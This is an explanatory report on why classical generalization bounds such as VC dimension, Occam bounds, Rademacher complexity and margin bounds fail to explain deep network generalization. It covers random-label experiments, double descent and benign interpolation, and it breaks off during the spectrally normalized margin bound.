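# Can simplicity explain which functions deep networks learn? Generalization bounds and why they are loose

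## What a generalization bound says (1971–1998)

A machine learning model generalizes when it does well on examples it wasn't trained on. Statistical learning theory tries to guarantee this mathematically. Under its guarantees, a model that makes few mistakes on its training data will also make few on new data, provided that it came from a simple enough set of candidates. Deep neural networks, the models behind almost all current AI, come from sets far too rich for these guarantees to apply, yet they do well on new data. Since about 2015, researchers have looked for another notion of simplicity that would explain why. Most of their attempts reuse a few older ideas, so this report starts with the older theory.

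### Networks, training and two kinds of error

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Each output of the last layer corresponds to a label, such as cat, ship or truck, and the largest output gives the answer. A deep network has many layers.

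Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. The usual method is gradient descent. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss. The training program moves each weight a little in that direction, then computes the directions again, and repeats this many thousands of times. In practice, each step uses only a small random batch of examples, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent.

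A network's training error is the share of its training examples that it gets wrong. Its test error is the share it gets wrong on fresh examples from the same source. With CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, researchers normally train on 50,000 photographs and estimate the test error on the other 10,000. The generalization gap is test error minus training error. A generalization bound is a theorem that, with high probability over the draw of the training data, test error is at most training error plus a stated complexity term.

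The theorems below all assume that the training examples and new examples are drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution, which need not be known. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) calls this the only unverifiable assumption in its setting and uses rain forecasting as an example. Rainy days come in runs, so weather records satisfy the assumption only approximately, though more closely if the days are far apart. The assumption is fairly safe for a set of photographs that has been shuffled and then split. None of the theorems covers a model applied to data from a different distribution.

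### From one function to many

Take a single function h that somebody picked before looking at any data. Each training example is then a toss of a biased coin, which lands on "mistake" with a probability equal to h's test error. The training error is the observed share of mistakes in n tosses, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a share can stray. The probability that the test error exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most

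e^(−2nε²).

With n = 50,000 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about one in 22,000. So for one function chosen in advance, training error is a very reliable guide to error on new data.

The argument does not apply to a trained function, because training chooses the function after seeing the data and for its low training error. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the extreme case of a function that returns the stored label for every training input and "no" for everything else. Its training error is zero. If the correct label is "yes" for half of all fresh inputs, and no fresh input exactly repeats a training input, its test error is one half.

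The remedy is to fix a hypothesis class H in advance, meaning the set of functions the learning method could return, and to demand that Hoeffding's inequality hold for all of them at once. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound, and it gives a probability of at most |H| · e^(−2nε²) that some function in the class has a gap above ε, where |H| is the number of functions. Set this equal to a small tolerated failure probability δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H satisfies

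test error ≤ training error + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The inequality covers every function in the class, so it holds however the training method picks one. Covering them all introduces the term ln|H| into the bound. This term grows only logarithmically with the number of functions, so the bound can still be useful when the class is enormous.

If the chosen function makes no training mistakes at all, a shorter argument does better. A function with test error above ε gets n fresh examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn). The union bound over the class then gives, for any function with zero training error,

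test error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

The square root has gone, which helps a good deal whenever the right-hand side is small.

Both versions treat the functions in H alike. They need not. Fix a code, again before seeing the data, that assigns each function a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. Strings of that kind obey Kraft's inequality: the sum of 2^(−length) over all of them is at most 1. So one can hand each function its own share of the failure probability, δ · 2^(−length), and the shares add up to no more than δ. A function with a description of L bits and no training mistakes then satisfies

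test error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Learning theorists call this an Occam bound, after the maxim to prefer the simpler explanation. The name goes back to *Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, 1987), which showed that any efficient procedure for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations is a learning algorithm by the formal definition of the time.

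With n = 50,000, as in CIFAR-10, and δ = 0.05, the bound on test error is about 0.14 for a function that fits all the training data and takes 10,000 bits to write down. (The square-root version would give 0.26.) A network with 1.6 million weights, written down in the most obvious way at 32 bits per weight, takes 51.2 million bits, and its bound is about 710. This bound holds but is uninformative, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. To bring the bound below 0.9, the error rate of blind guessing on ten equally common categories, the description would have to fit into about 65,000 bits, enough for about 2,000 weights at 32 bits each.

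### Counting behaviours instead of functions

Counting bits of storage is a crude way to measure a class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, who call it the "discretization trick", note that the result depends on how a particular machine represents numbers. Counting bits also seems to overstate the size of a class. For example, a threshold rule on a line labels every point to the left of its threshold "yes". There are infinitely many such rules, but they can label n given points in only n + 1 different ways, because the labelling depends only on which points lie to the left of the threshold.

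Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, turned this observation into a theory. The results were several years old by then: Vapnik and Chervonenkis had them in draft in July 1966 and announced them in 1968. Their proof imagines a second sample of n examples alongside the real one. If some function's training error lies more than ε from its test error, then its error rates on the two samples probably differ by at least ε/2. That step removes the unknown test error from the problem, and what remains concerns only 2n points. Two functions that label those points identically now count as one. For each distinct labelling, shuffling the points at random between the samples seldom produces a large difference, and a union bound over the labellings finishes the job. The probability that any function in the class has a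 gap larger than ε, in either direction, is at most

4 · m(2n) · e^(−ε²n/8),

where m(2n), the growth function, is the largest number of labellings the class can produce on 2n points. (The theorem asks for n to be at least 2/ε².)

The bound depends on how fast m grows, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that there are only two possibilities. Either the class can produce all 2^n labellings of some set of n points for every n, so that m(n) = 2^n, or m(n) eventually grows no faster than a fixed power of n. A class shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every labelling of them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1, because no threshold of this kind labels the left of two points "no" and the right one "yes". Intervals have VC dimension 2. Rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4, because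 a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of any five points must contain all five.

For rectangles and 50,000 training examples, m(2n) is at most about 2 × 10^19, compared with 2^100,000 conceivable labellings. With δ = 0.05, the theorem then guarantees that training and test error differ by less than 0.09 for every rectangle at once. The bound is not sharp, but it covers an infinite class and every possible source of data without counting bits.

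The theorem establishes uniform convergence. A class of functions has this property if, for any margin ε and failure probability δ, there is a number of examples beyond which, with probability at least 1 − δ, training and test error are within ε of each other for all functions in the class at once. The same number must work for every source of examples.

A later measure of richness, Rademacher complexity, looks at the inputs actually in the training set. Label those inputs by fair coin flips, +1 or −1. Find the function in the class that agrees best with the flips, and record its agreements minus its disagreements, divided by n. The average of this number over all possible flips is the Rademacher complexity of the class on that sample. A class with a single function scores 0, because no fixed function can match coin flips on average. A class that shatters the training inputs scores 1. For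 functions with outputs +1 and −1 the corresponding theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + Rademacher complexity + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

The coin flips come from the shuffling step above, where swapping an example between the two samples flips the sign of its contribution. VC dimension considers the worst possible set of inputs, but a class may be much less flexible on the inputs that actually occur. Measuring flexibility on those inputs can therefore give stronger bounds for the same class, as Sterkenburg (2023) notes in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*. It cannot help if the class fits random labels on those inputs.

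### Which classes are learnable

Uniform convergence is sufficient for learning, because if every function's training error is close to its test error, the function with the lowest training error has nearly the lowest test error in the class. For functions with two possible answers, it is also necessary. A class is learnable if some method, given enough examples, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a function whose test error is within ε of the best in the class. The same number of examples must be enough for every source of data. By the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, a class of two-answer functions is learnable if and only if its VC dimension d is finite, and minimizing training error is then enough to learn it. The number of examples required is (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε², up to constant factors.

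The "only if" half has a short proof. Suppose a class shatters some set of 2n inputs, and the source draws each of them with equal probability. A learner with n examples has seen labels for at most half of the inputs. Whatever labels the rest have, some function in the class fits both them and the labels already seen, so the seen labels carry no information about the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use this to prove that for any learning method there is a labelling on which, with probability at least 1/7, the method has a test error of at least 1/8, even though some function in the class makes no mistakes.

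A huge or infinite VC dimension rules out a guarantee that holds for every source of data, because an adversary can pick a labelling that defeats the learner. A method may still do well on a particular source, such as photographs of cats. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) stress in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that a rich class may work perfectly well for a restricted collection of sources that suit it. So the success of deep networks contradicts no theorem, even though their VC dimension is far too large for these guarantees to apply usefully. But the guarantees don't explain that success.

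A low VC dimension does not guarantee a low error either. The theorem compares the learner's error with that of the best function in the class, which may itself be high. Enlarging the class makes it more likely to contain a good function, but can also widen the gap between training and test error. The theorem does not determine which class to choose, so that choice has to be made on other grounds.

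### Structural risk minimization

Vapnik and Chervonenkis had a partial answer to that problem too, which Vapnik's books later made standard under the name structural risk minimization. The method uses a sequence of classes, each richer than the last. For example, classifiers on the line built from polynomials of degree k have VC dimension k + 1, while the class built from all polynomials has infinite VC dimension and is not learnable in the sense above. The method divides the failure probability δ among the degrees, in shares that add up to no more than δ. Each class then has its own bound, weaker for higher degrees, and all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The method returns the function that minimizes the sum of training error and the complexity term of its class.

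Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate this with polynomials of degree 2, 3 and 10 fitted to one small data set. The tenth-degree curve has the lowest training error but overfits badly, the quadratic underfits, and structural risk minimization selects degree 3. Learning without knowing the right degree in advance takes few extra examples, since their number grows only with the logarithm of the degree. But nobody can say beforehand how many examples will be enough, because that now depends on which function turns out to be the good one.

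The Occam bound is the special case in which every class in the sequence holds one function and the share of δ is 2^(−length). Regularization, which adds a penalty to the loss (for large weights, say), is a looser version of the same approach. Practitioners seldom computed the complexity terms, which were too pessimistic to use directly. They used the theory more as a reason to think that trading some fit for simplicity was sound.

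Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this reason does not require the world to be simple. The derivations do not assume that the true rule has a low degree or a short description. When a method chooses from a small class of functions, its training error is a reliable estimate of its error on new data, and if the class was a bad choice, a high training error will probably show it.

### A simple class and a simple function

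In these theorems, simplicity is a property of the whole class of functions. VC dimension is not a useful measure of an individual function, because a class with one member has dimension 0 however complicated that member is. A class with low VC dimension can contain complicated functions, and one with high VC dimension can contain simple ones. People nonetheless tend to take these theorems to mean that simple functions generalize.

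A family of functions with only one parameter can have infinite VC dimension. One example is the family of sine waves, where a function answers "yes" at x when sin(θx) is positive and θ is the only adjustable number. If θ/π is written as a binary fraction, the sign of the wave at the point 2^k depends on the k-th binary digit. It is positive for a 0 and negative for a 1, provided there is another 1 later in the expansion. Since a real number can have unlimited digits, θ can encode any sequence of labels for the points 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. If θ is stored in 64 bits, the family has at most 2^64 functions and a VC dimension of at most 64, which suggests that the number of parameters is the wrong thing to count. Sterkenburg reports that in 1998 Vapnik called Occam's razor, read as a preference for few parameters, "misleading" because the theory did not support it, and suggested that statistical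 inference should perhaps discard it.

Conversely, a class can be tiny and consist entirely of complicated functions. The most general measure of a single function's complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function in a programming language fixed in advance. Suppose a computer generates 5,000 random programs of a million bits each, every one of them a rule for sorting photographs. Almost certainly none of the programs has a description much shorter than itself. If the list is fixed before the data are collected, and one of the rules gets all 50,000 training examples right, the finite-class bound puts that rule's test error below 0.0003 with 95% confidence. The bound would be the same for 5,000 short programs. A random list will almost never contain a rule that fits the data, however, and the bound does not address how likely a fit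 is.

Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, makes the same argument with a different list of rules, those whose serial numbers in some enumeration are m^(m^m) for prime m. These rules are in fact simple in Kolmogorov's sense, because "run rule number m^(m^m)" is itself a short program. His explanation still holds, though. There are few short strings, so a search among short descriptions is a search in a small space, and the bound comes entirely from that small size. Judea Pearl made the same point in 1978. In a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, he wrote that simplicity is "only incidental to the analysis" and that any other set with equally many members would have served.

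The philosopher Daniel Herrmann extended the argument in 2020 to "Anti-Occam" algorithms, which favour the most complex hypotheses and supposedly learn just as efficiently. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply that Herrmann leaves out key parts of the definition of an Occam algorithm, and that no Anti-Occam algorithm is possible once those parts are restored. They regard Occam algorithms as a pragmatic basis for building working methods and do not defend them as a justification of Occam's razor. Shalizi thinks Herrmann's algorithms are well defined, but that both they and the original Occam algorithms depend on a choice of representation.

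This dependence on the language is the deeper difficulty. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the Kolmogorov complexity of every function by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program in one language that interprets the other. But that constant can be arbitrarily large, so the theorem guarantees very little about any particular function. Kolmogorov complexity also can't be computed in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David imagine two functions, one with a 3-bit description and the other with a 100,000-bit description, and a second language in which the lengths are reversed. With 50,000 examples and no training mistakes, a 3-bit description gives a bound of 0.0001 and a 100,000-bit description gives 1.4. Both bounds are valid for the same function, as long as somebody fixed the language before the data arrived. Choosing the language afterwards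 to suit the function that training found is cheating, for the same reason that choosing the function afterwards was. Researchers in the 2020s dispute whether simple functions as such tend to generalize in any further sense, and no theorem has settled the question.

### Vacuous and tight

A bound is vacuous if it is no lower than the error rate of guessing, which is 0.5 for two equally common answers and 0.9 for ten. The bound of 710 above is vacuous by a wide margin. A bound is tight if it is close to the true test error. For a network that misclassifies 5% of new photographs into ten categories, a bound of 0.6 is non-vacuous but still far from tight.

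None of this machinery is needed just to measure how well a trained network does. The 10,000 photographs set aside for testing played no part in choosing the network, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as a single function fixed in advance. With 95% confidence, its test error is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the error rate observed on those photographs. Langford describes an exact version of this test-set bound as "perfectly tight", in the sense that it fails almost exactly as often as it is allowed to. But the test-set bound can't explain why the network succeeded. A bound computed from the training data and some property of the network might, because that property would be a candidate for the reason. A vacuous bound is therefore disappointing even when the test error is already known.

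For the worst source of data, the sample sizes in the fundamental theorem can't be reduced by more than a constant factor, and Langford proves that the Occam bound can't be improved without extra information. A tighter bound for a deep network therefore has to use information that these theorems ignore, about the data or about which of the network's many functions training selects.

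## Random labels and the failure of VC dimension (2015–2021)

The VC dimension of a neural network grows with both its number of weights and its number of layers. Most image classifiers of the 2010s used the ReLU, the simple function that replaces every negative number with zero. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved how large the VC dimension of such networks can get. With W weights in L layers it is at most a constant times W·L·log W, and some networks of that size reach a smaller constant times W·L·log(W/L). Practical networks have far fewer layers than weights, so the two limits differ only by a constant factor, and the worst case is about

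W · L · log W.

The networks in the proof of the lower limit store labels in the binary digits of their weights, much as the sine wave stores them in the digits of θ. The first layer selects a weight, and later layers extract its digits a few at a time until they reach the one that holds the input's label. Deeper networks can extract more digits from each weight, which is why L appears in the formula.

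A small CIFAR-10 version of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image recognition contest in 2012, has 1,387,786 weights in five layers. The formula gives it a VC dimension of about 140 million. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the formula omits a constant and concerns the worst network of a given size. Under the fundamental theorem, guaranteeing a test error within 0.1 of the best in the class requires something like 14 billion examples, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 for training.

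The bound would be useless even if the VC dimension were much smaller. If a class can label 100,000 inputs in every possible way, then m(2n) is 2^100,000 for n = 50,000. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality then gives an upper bound of about e^63,000 on the probability of a gap above 1, even though such a gap is impossible.

Weaker versions of the formula date from the 1990s, so theorists had long known that the guarantees required more examples than weights. But the guarantees might still apply to larger networks if training reached only a small, simple part of the class, because the relevant VC dimension would then be that of the part.

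### Test error past the point of perfect fit

If the number of weights controlled overfitting, adding weights to a network that already fits its training data perfectly should make it worse on new data. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) tested this in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* by training networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They shrank the images to 100 pixels and used no regularization.

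On MNIST, 32 units were enough to fit all 50,000 training images. Larger networks could not fit any better, but their test error kept falling. It did not go up even when the networks had more weights than training examples.

Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether larger networks generalize better because they can approximate the true rule more closely. They trained a tiny network, with 4 units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and replaced every label in the data with that network's answer. A network of that size could now represent the true rule exactly, so extra units could not improve the approximation. With only 2,000 training images, test error still fell as networks grew past the size needed to fit the training data perfectly. The same happened when they replaced 5% of the labels with random ones. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered test error slightly but did not change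 the trend.

Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that something other than network size was limiting complexity. They suspected that training favours solutions that are small by another measure, perhaps the overall size of the weights.

### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether training is confined to a simple part of the function class. They took standard networks and replaced every training label with one drawn at random, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled "airplane". They used the same stochastic gradient descent settings as for the true labels. The random labels were unrelated to the images, so there was no general pattern to learn.

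It did not. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10, in percent, with all regularizers off. Inception is a family of image classifiers, and batch normalization rescales the numbers passing between its layers.

| Network | Weights | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 0 | 14.3 | 0 | 90.2 |
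| Small Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 0 | 18.0 | 0 | 89.9 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 0 | 23.9 | 0.2 | 90.1 |
| Plain network, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 0 | 47.6 | 0 | 89.5 |
| Plain network, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 0 | 49.5 | 0.7 | 89.4 |

Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by what Zhang and colleagues describe as a small constant factor. They also altered the images instead of the labels, either scrambling the pixels of each photograph in a different order or replacing the photographs with random noise. The networks fitted these data perfectly too, and training started to make progress sooner than with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images are easier to label arbitrarily because they lie further apart than photographs of similar things. When they randomized only some of the labels, the networks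 fitted every mixture perfectly, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

Nearly the same thing happened on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. A full-size Inception network got 95.2% of the random training labels right, with no adjustment to the training settings.

It is easy to prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. For the cropped CIFAR-10 photographs, that is 102,352 weights. The network first projects every input onto a line, in a direction that keeps the inputs apart. Each ReLU unit responds only to inputs beyond a certain point on the line, and the points are placed so that each input activates one more unit than the input before it. The first input activates one unit, whose output weight can be set to give the right answer. The second input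 activates that unit and one more, whose output weight corrects the remaining error, and the same process continues for the other inputs. The experiments also showed that ordinary training finds weights that fit random labels, with little extra effort, in networks not designed for memorizing.

### Turning the regularizers off

Zhang and colleagues tested whether regularization kept networks simple when the labels were true. They compared runs with and without three common regularizers: weight decay, data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images, such as different crops) and dropout (switching off random units during training).

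Regularization changed test error modestly on CIFAR-10. The small Inception network had a test error of 11.0% with augmentation and weight decay, 10.7% with augmentation alone, 14.0% with weight decay alone and 14.3% with neither. AlexNet's test error ranged from 18.8% to 23.9%. On ImageNet, test error was 22.2% with all three regularizers, 27.1% with augmentation alone and 40.2% with none, compared with 99.9% for random guessing.

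Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization is neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for good generalization. The evidence that it is not sufficient is fairly clear, since Inception still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels with dropout and weight decay on, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10. The claim that it is not necessary needs some care, because regularization helped a lot on ImageNet, where the gap between training and test error was about 14 percentage points with all regularizers and about 40 with none. But regularization cannot explain why a network trained without it still classified 60% of new images correctly across 1,000 categories.

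### What the random labels rule out

Zhang and colleagues use "effective capacity" to mean the size of the set of functions that one network and one training method can return across all possible labellings of the training images. If this set were simple enough for uniform convergence with 50,000 examples, the gap between training and test error would be small for every source of data.

Photographs with random labels are one such source. No function can predict random labels better than chance, so test error is 90% whatever function training returns. If the gap between training and test error were small, training error would also be nearly 90%, but it was zero. The set of functions that training can reach is therefore not simple, and replacing the whole class with that set does not give a useful bound.

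The same reasoning applies to any bound whose complexity term depends only on the hypothesis class, the number of examples and δ. This term is the same for the true-label and random-label runs. It must be at least 0.9 for the bound to hold on random labels, so the bound is vacuous for the true labels too, although the actual gap for Inception was 0.14. Rademacher complexity has the same problem, since it is close to its maximum of 1 for networks that fit random labels perfectly.

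Properties of the training method fail in the same way if they ignore the data. The best-known example is uniform stability, which is the most that the loss on any input can change when one training example is replaced, whatever the training set. Because it is a maximum over all training sets, it is the same for true and random labels. Hardt and Recht, two of Zhang's coauthors, had earlier used it with Yoram Singer to derive a bound that depends on the number of training steps. For networks, the bound was useful only for a very few passes over the data. Limiting training time would also do little to separate true labels from random ones, since networks needed only slightly longer to fit random labels.

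None of this applies to measures that can differ between the two trained networks, which have the same architecture but different weights and compute different functions. Description length is an example of how such a measure could help. Suppose we fix a code for functions before drawing the random labels. At most 2^166,000 functions have descriptions of 166,000 bits or fewer, and each matches 50,000 labels drawn at random from ten classes with probability 10^−50,000, or about 2^−166,096. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about 2^−96. So a network that has memorized the random labels almost certainly needs more than 166,000 bits to describe, and its Occam bound is at least 2.3, which is vacuous, as it has to be. The network trained on true labels may have a far shorter description, but the experiment does not show that it does, or that anyone could find it.

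Sterkenburg and colleagues relay a similar remark by the mathematician Mikhail Belkin that the random-label results do not yet rule out bounds that depend on the data, such as those based on how confidently a network classifies its training examples.

Zhang and colleagues tested one candidate explanation, that solutions with smaller weights generalize better. In a linear model, gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the training data perfectly. They fitted a model of this type to MNIST, using a kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between images, instead of a network. It fitted every training label and got 1.2% of the test images wrong. Preprocessing the images halved the test error to 0.6% but increased the size of the weights from about 220 to 390. At least in this comparison, smaller weights did not go with better generalization.

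In 2021 they republished the paper as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, with a survey of later work. It lists many tighter bounds, including PAC-Bayes bounds, and much work on the implicit bias of training, but still describes a full mathematical account as a challenge.

### Double descent

In the usual account of underfitting and overfitting, test error follows a U-shaped curve as model size grows, with its minimum at an intermediate size. Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal proposed extending this curve in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). In their experiments, test error followed the U and peaked near the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Beyond the threshold it fell again, sometimes below the U's minimum. They called this pattern double descent.

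Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of p features and learns from n noisy examples. If p is well below n, much of the noise averages out. If p equals n, only one set of weights fits the data, noise included, and it often contains huge positive and negative weights whose effects cancel on the training examples but not on new ones. If p is far above n, infinitely many sets of weights fit. The usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares, and its weights can be much smaller than when p equals n.

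So the second descent depends on which perfect fit the method picks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that double descent does not mean larger models always generalize better, because the curve changes with the noise, the features, the training method and the regularization. Theorists can derive double descent rigorously for linear regression and kernel methods, but a complete theory "remains elusive", according to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (November 2026).

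Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, objected that some of the curves are an artefact of a horizontal axis that combines two ways of adding parameters. Belkin and his coauthors had reported double descent for decision trees, which sort inputs into groups called leaves and predict the average label of each leaf. They first enlarged a single tree until it could have no more leaves, then added parameters by averaging over more trees. The second descent begins exactly at this switch. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier, and they found no double descent when they varied only the number of leaves or only the number of trees.

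In linear regression the switch is harder to see. Once the number of features p exceeds the number of training examples n, choosing the smallest weights that fit the data is equivalent to first compressing the features into n combinations, without using the labels, and then fitting one ordinary weight to each combination. Adding more features therefore only improves the combinations, and the number of fitted weights stays at n.

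Curth and colleagues then replaced the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. All the methods they studied predict with a weighted sum of the training labels. Their measure is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over test inputs and multiplied by n, the number of training examples. For a method that averages the k nearest training examples, it equals n/k, so more averaging means fewer effective parameters. The double descent curves for trees, linear regression and boosting (which adds up many small trees) became U-shaped when plotted against this number.

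They deliberately left out deep networks. A follow-up, *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024), approximates a network's training by a sequence of linear steps, partly to treat networks in the same way, but it covers only particular examples. Even if the objection extends to deep networks, it would not support VC dimension, because the effective number of parameters depends on the trained model and the inputs it is given. A U-shaped curve plotted against that number would favour measuring the complexity of the trained model on those inputs.

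### Perfect fit to noisy data

Real labels contain mistakes and ambiguous cases. When a model fits all of them and still predicts well, Sterkenburg and colleagues call this benign interpolation, though "benign overfitting" is the more common name. Let q be the test error of the best possible function, which is above zero because of this label noise. A model that fits the training data perfectly has a training error of zero and a test error of at least q. Its generalization gap, and any valid bound on that gap, must therefore be at least q, however much data there is.

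So no theorem in which the gap shrinks to zero with more data can apply to such a model. The remaining bounds could still be informative, since a bound of 0.06 would be excellent when q = 0.05. Sterkenburg and colleagues call them vacuous, which seems too strong if vacuous means no better than guessing. But label noise raises some bounds by much more than q. If 5% of 50,000 ten-way labels are wrong at random, recording which ones and how takes about 22,000 bits. Any function that fits all the labels must encode that information, so its Occam bound cannot be much below 0.3, even if its test error is close to 0.05.

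Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, give a related argument for predicting numbers with squared loss. Many bounds hold for every distribution of inputs, so they also hold when the test inputs are the training inputs with fresh noise in their labels. On that test, the squared error of a model that has memorized the old noise exceeds the best possible by the full noise level. The bound must allow for this excess however large the training set is, so explaining benign interpolation requires assumptions about the inputs.

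In the cases where they could explain it, the learned function splits into two parts,

learned function = simple part + spiky part.

The spiky part equals the difference between the recorded labels and the simple part at the training inputs, and is close to zero almost everywhere else. A new input seldom lands on a spike, so the simple part usually determines the prediction.

The easiest example is a method that predicts by averaging the labels of nearby training examples, with more weight on closer ones. If the weight goes to infinity as the distance goes to zero, the prediction at each training input is exactly its recorded label, while predictions elsewhere are still averages over a neighbourhood. With a suitable weighting, this method learns as fast as any method can for functions of a given smoothness. The size of the neighbourhood determines how well the method predicts, but the training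 error can't be used to choose that size because it is zero for every size. Copying the label of the nearest example also fits the training data perfectly, but it does no averaging, and its error can remain as high as twice the best possible.

When linear regression uses the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly, its predictions depend mainly on the few directions in which the inputs vary a lot. The model has to fit the noise using the remaining directions. This does little harm if those directions are numerous compared with n, have similar variances, and have a small total variance. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of input distributions, interpolation is benign exactly when these conditions hold.

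They conjecture that deep networks split in the same way, and that classical uniform convergence holds for the simple part. Their proofs cover linear models, kernel models and two-layer networks that behave almost like linear ones, and none shows a benefit from depth. If the conjecture is right, a measure of the whole trained function will overstate its complexity whenever the labels are noisy, because it also counts the spikes.

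## Bounds from weight size and margin (2017–2026)

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro suspected in 2014 that training favours networks whose weights are small overall. A bound that depended on the size of the weights instead of their number could be informative even for an overparameterized network, and could differ between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels. Peter Bartlett had proved such bounds for two-layer networks in the 1990s, and concluded in the title of his 1998 paper that "the size of the weights is more important than the size of the network". His bounds used the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one unit.

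### Why size can matter more than number

A linear classifier with labels y = +1 or −1 multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products to get w·x, and outputs the sign of the sum. Its margin on an example is y(w·x). A correct prediction has a positive margin, which is larger the further w·x is from zero, where the prediction would flip. If no input vector is longer than B and every training example has a margin of at least γ, then any change to w shorter than γ/B leaves all the training predictions the same. The exact weights therefore hardly matter, so the class of linear classifiers is effectively smaller than it looks.

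Rademacher complexity makes this precise. Consider all classifiers whose weight vector has length at most R, and label the training inputs by coin flips. The w that agrees best with the flips points in the direction of the sum of the inputs, each taken with its random sign. That sum is a random walk of n steps, and in any number of dimensions it ends on average at most B√n from where it started. The complexity is therefore at most RB/√n. To connect this to errors, theorists use a loss that equals 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a margin of γ or more, and falls in a straight line in between. The slope of that line brings in a factor 1/γ, and with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier in the class satisfies

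test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + 2RB/(γ√n) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

With n = 50,000 and RB/γ = 10, the middle term is 0.09, whether the classifier has a hundred weights or a billion.

Doubling w doubles both R and the margin γ, so R/γ stays the same, as it should, because none of the answers change. In a ReLU network with L layers, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^L, so a bound for such a network has to divide the margin by something that grows equally fast. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), points out that a margin bound without this correction would not be valid, because anyone could make it arbitrarily small by scaling up the weights.

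### The spectrally normalized bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, found a correction for deep networks. With several labels, the margin on an example is the output for the correct label minus the largest of the other outputs. For ReLU networks the theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

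test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + C · B · R / (γ√n) + a term of order √( ln(1/δ) / n ).

B is now the typical (root-mean-square) length of the training inputs. C stands for constants and logarithms, including the logarithm of the width of the widest layer. R is the spectral complexity of the network:

R = (s₁ · s₂ ⋯ s_L) · ( (d₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (d_L/s_L)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

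Here sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i's weight matrix, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any vector. The product of these norms is a Lipschitz constant for the network, a limit on how far its output can move when its input moves by one unit. The number dᵢ measures how far layer i's weight matrix is from a reference matrix fixed before seeing the data. It is the sum of the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors after the reference matrix has been subtracted. The reference can be zero for AlexNet, but Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, for a ResNet, whose layers make small changes to what they receive.

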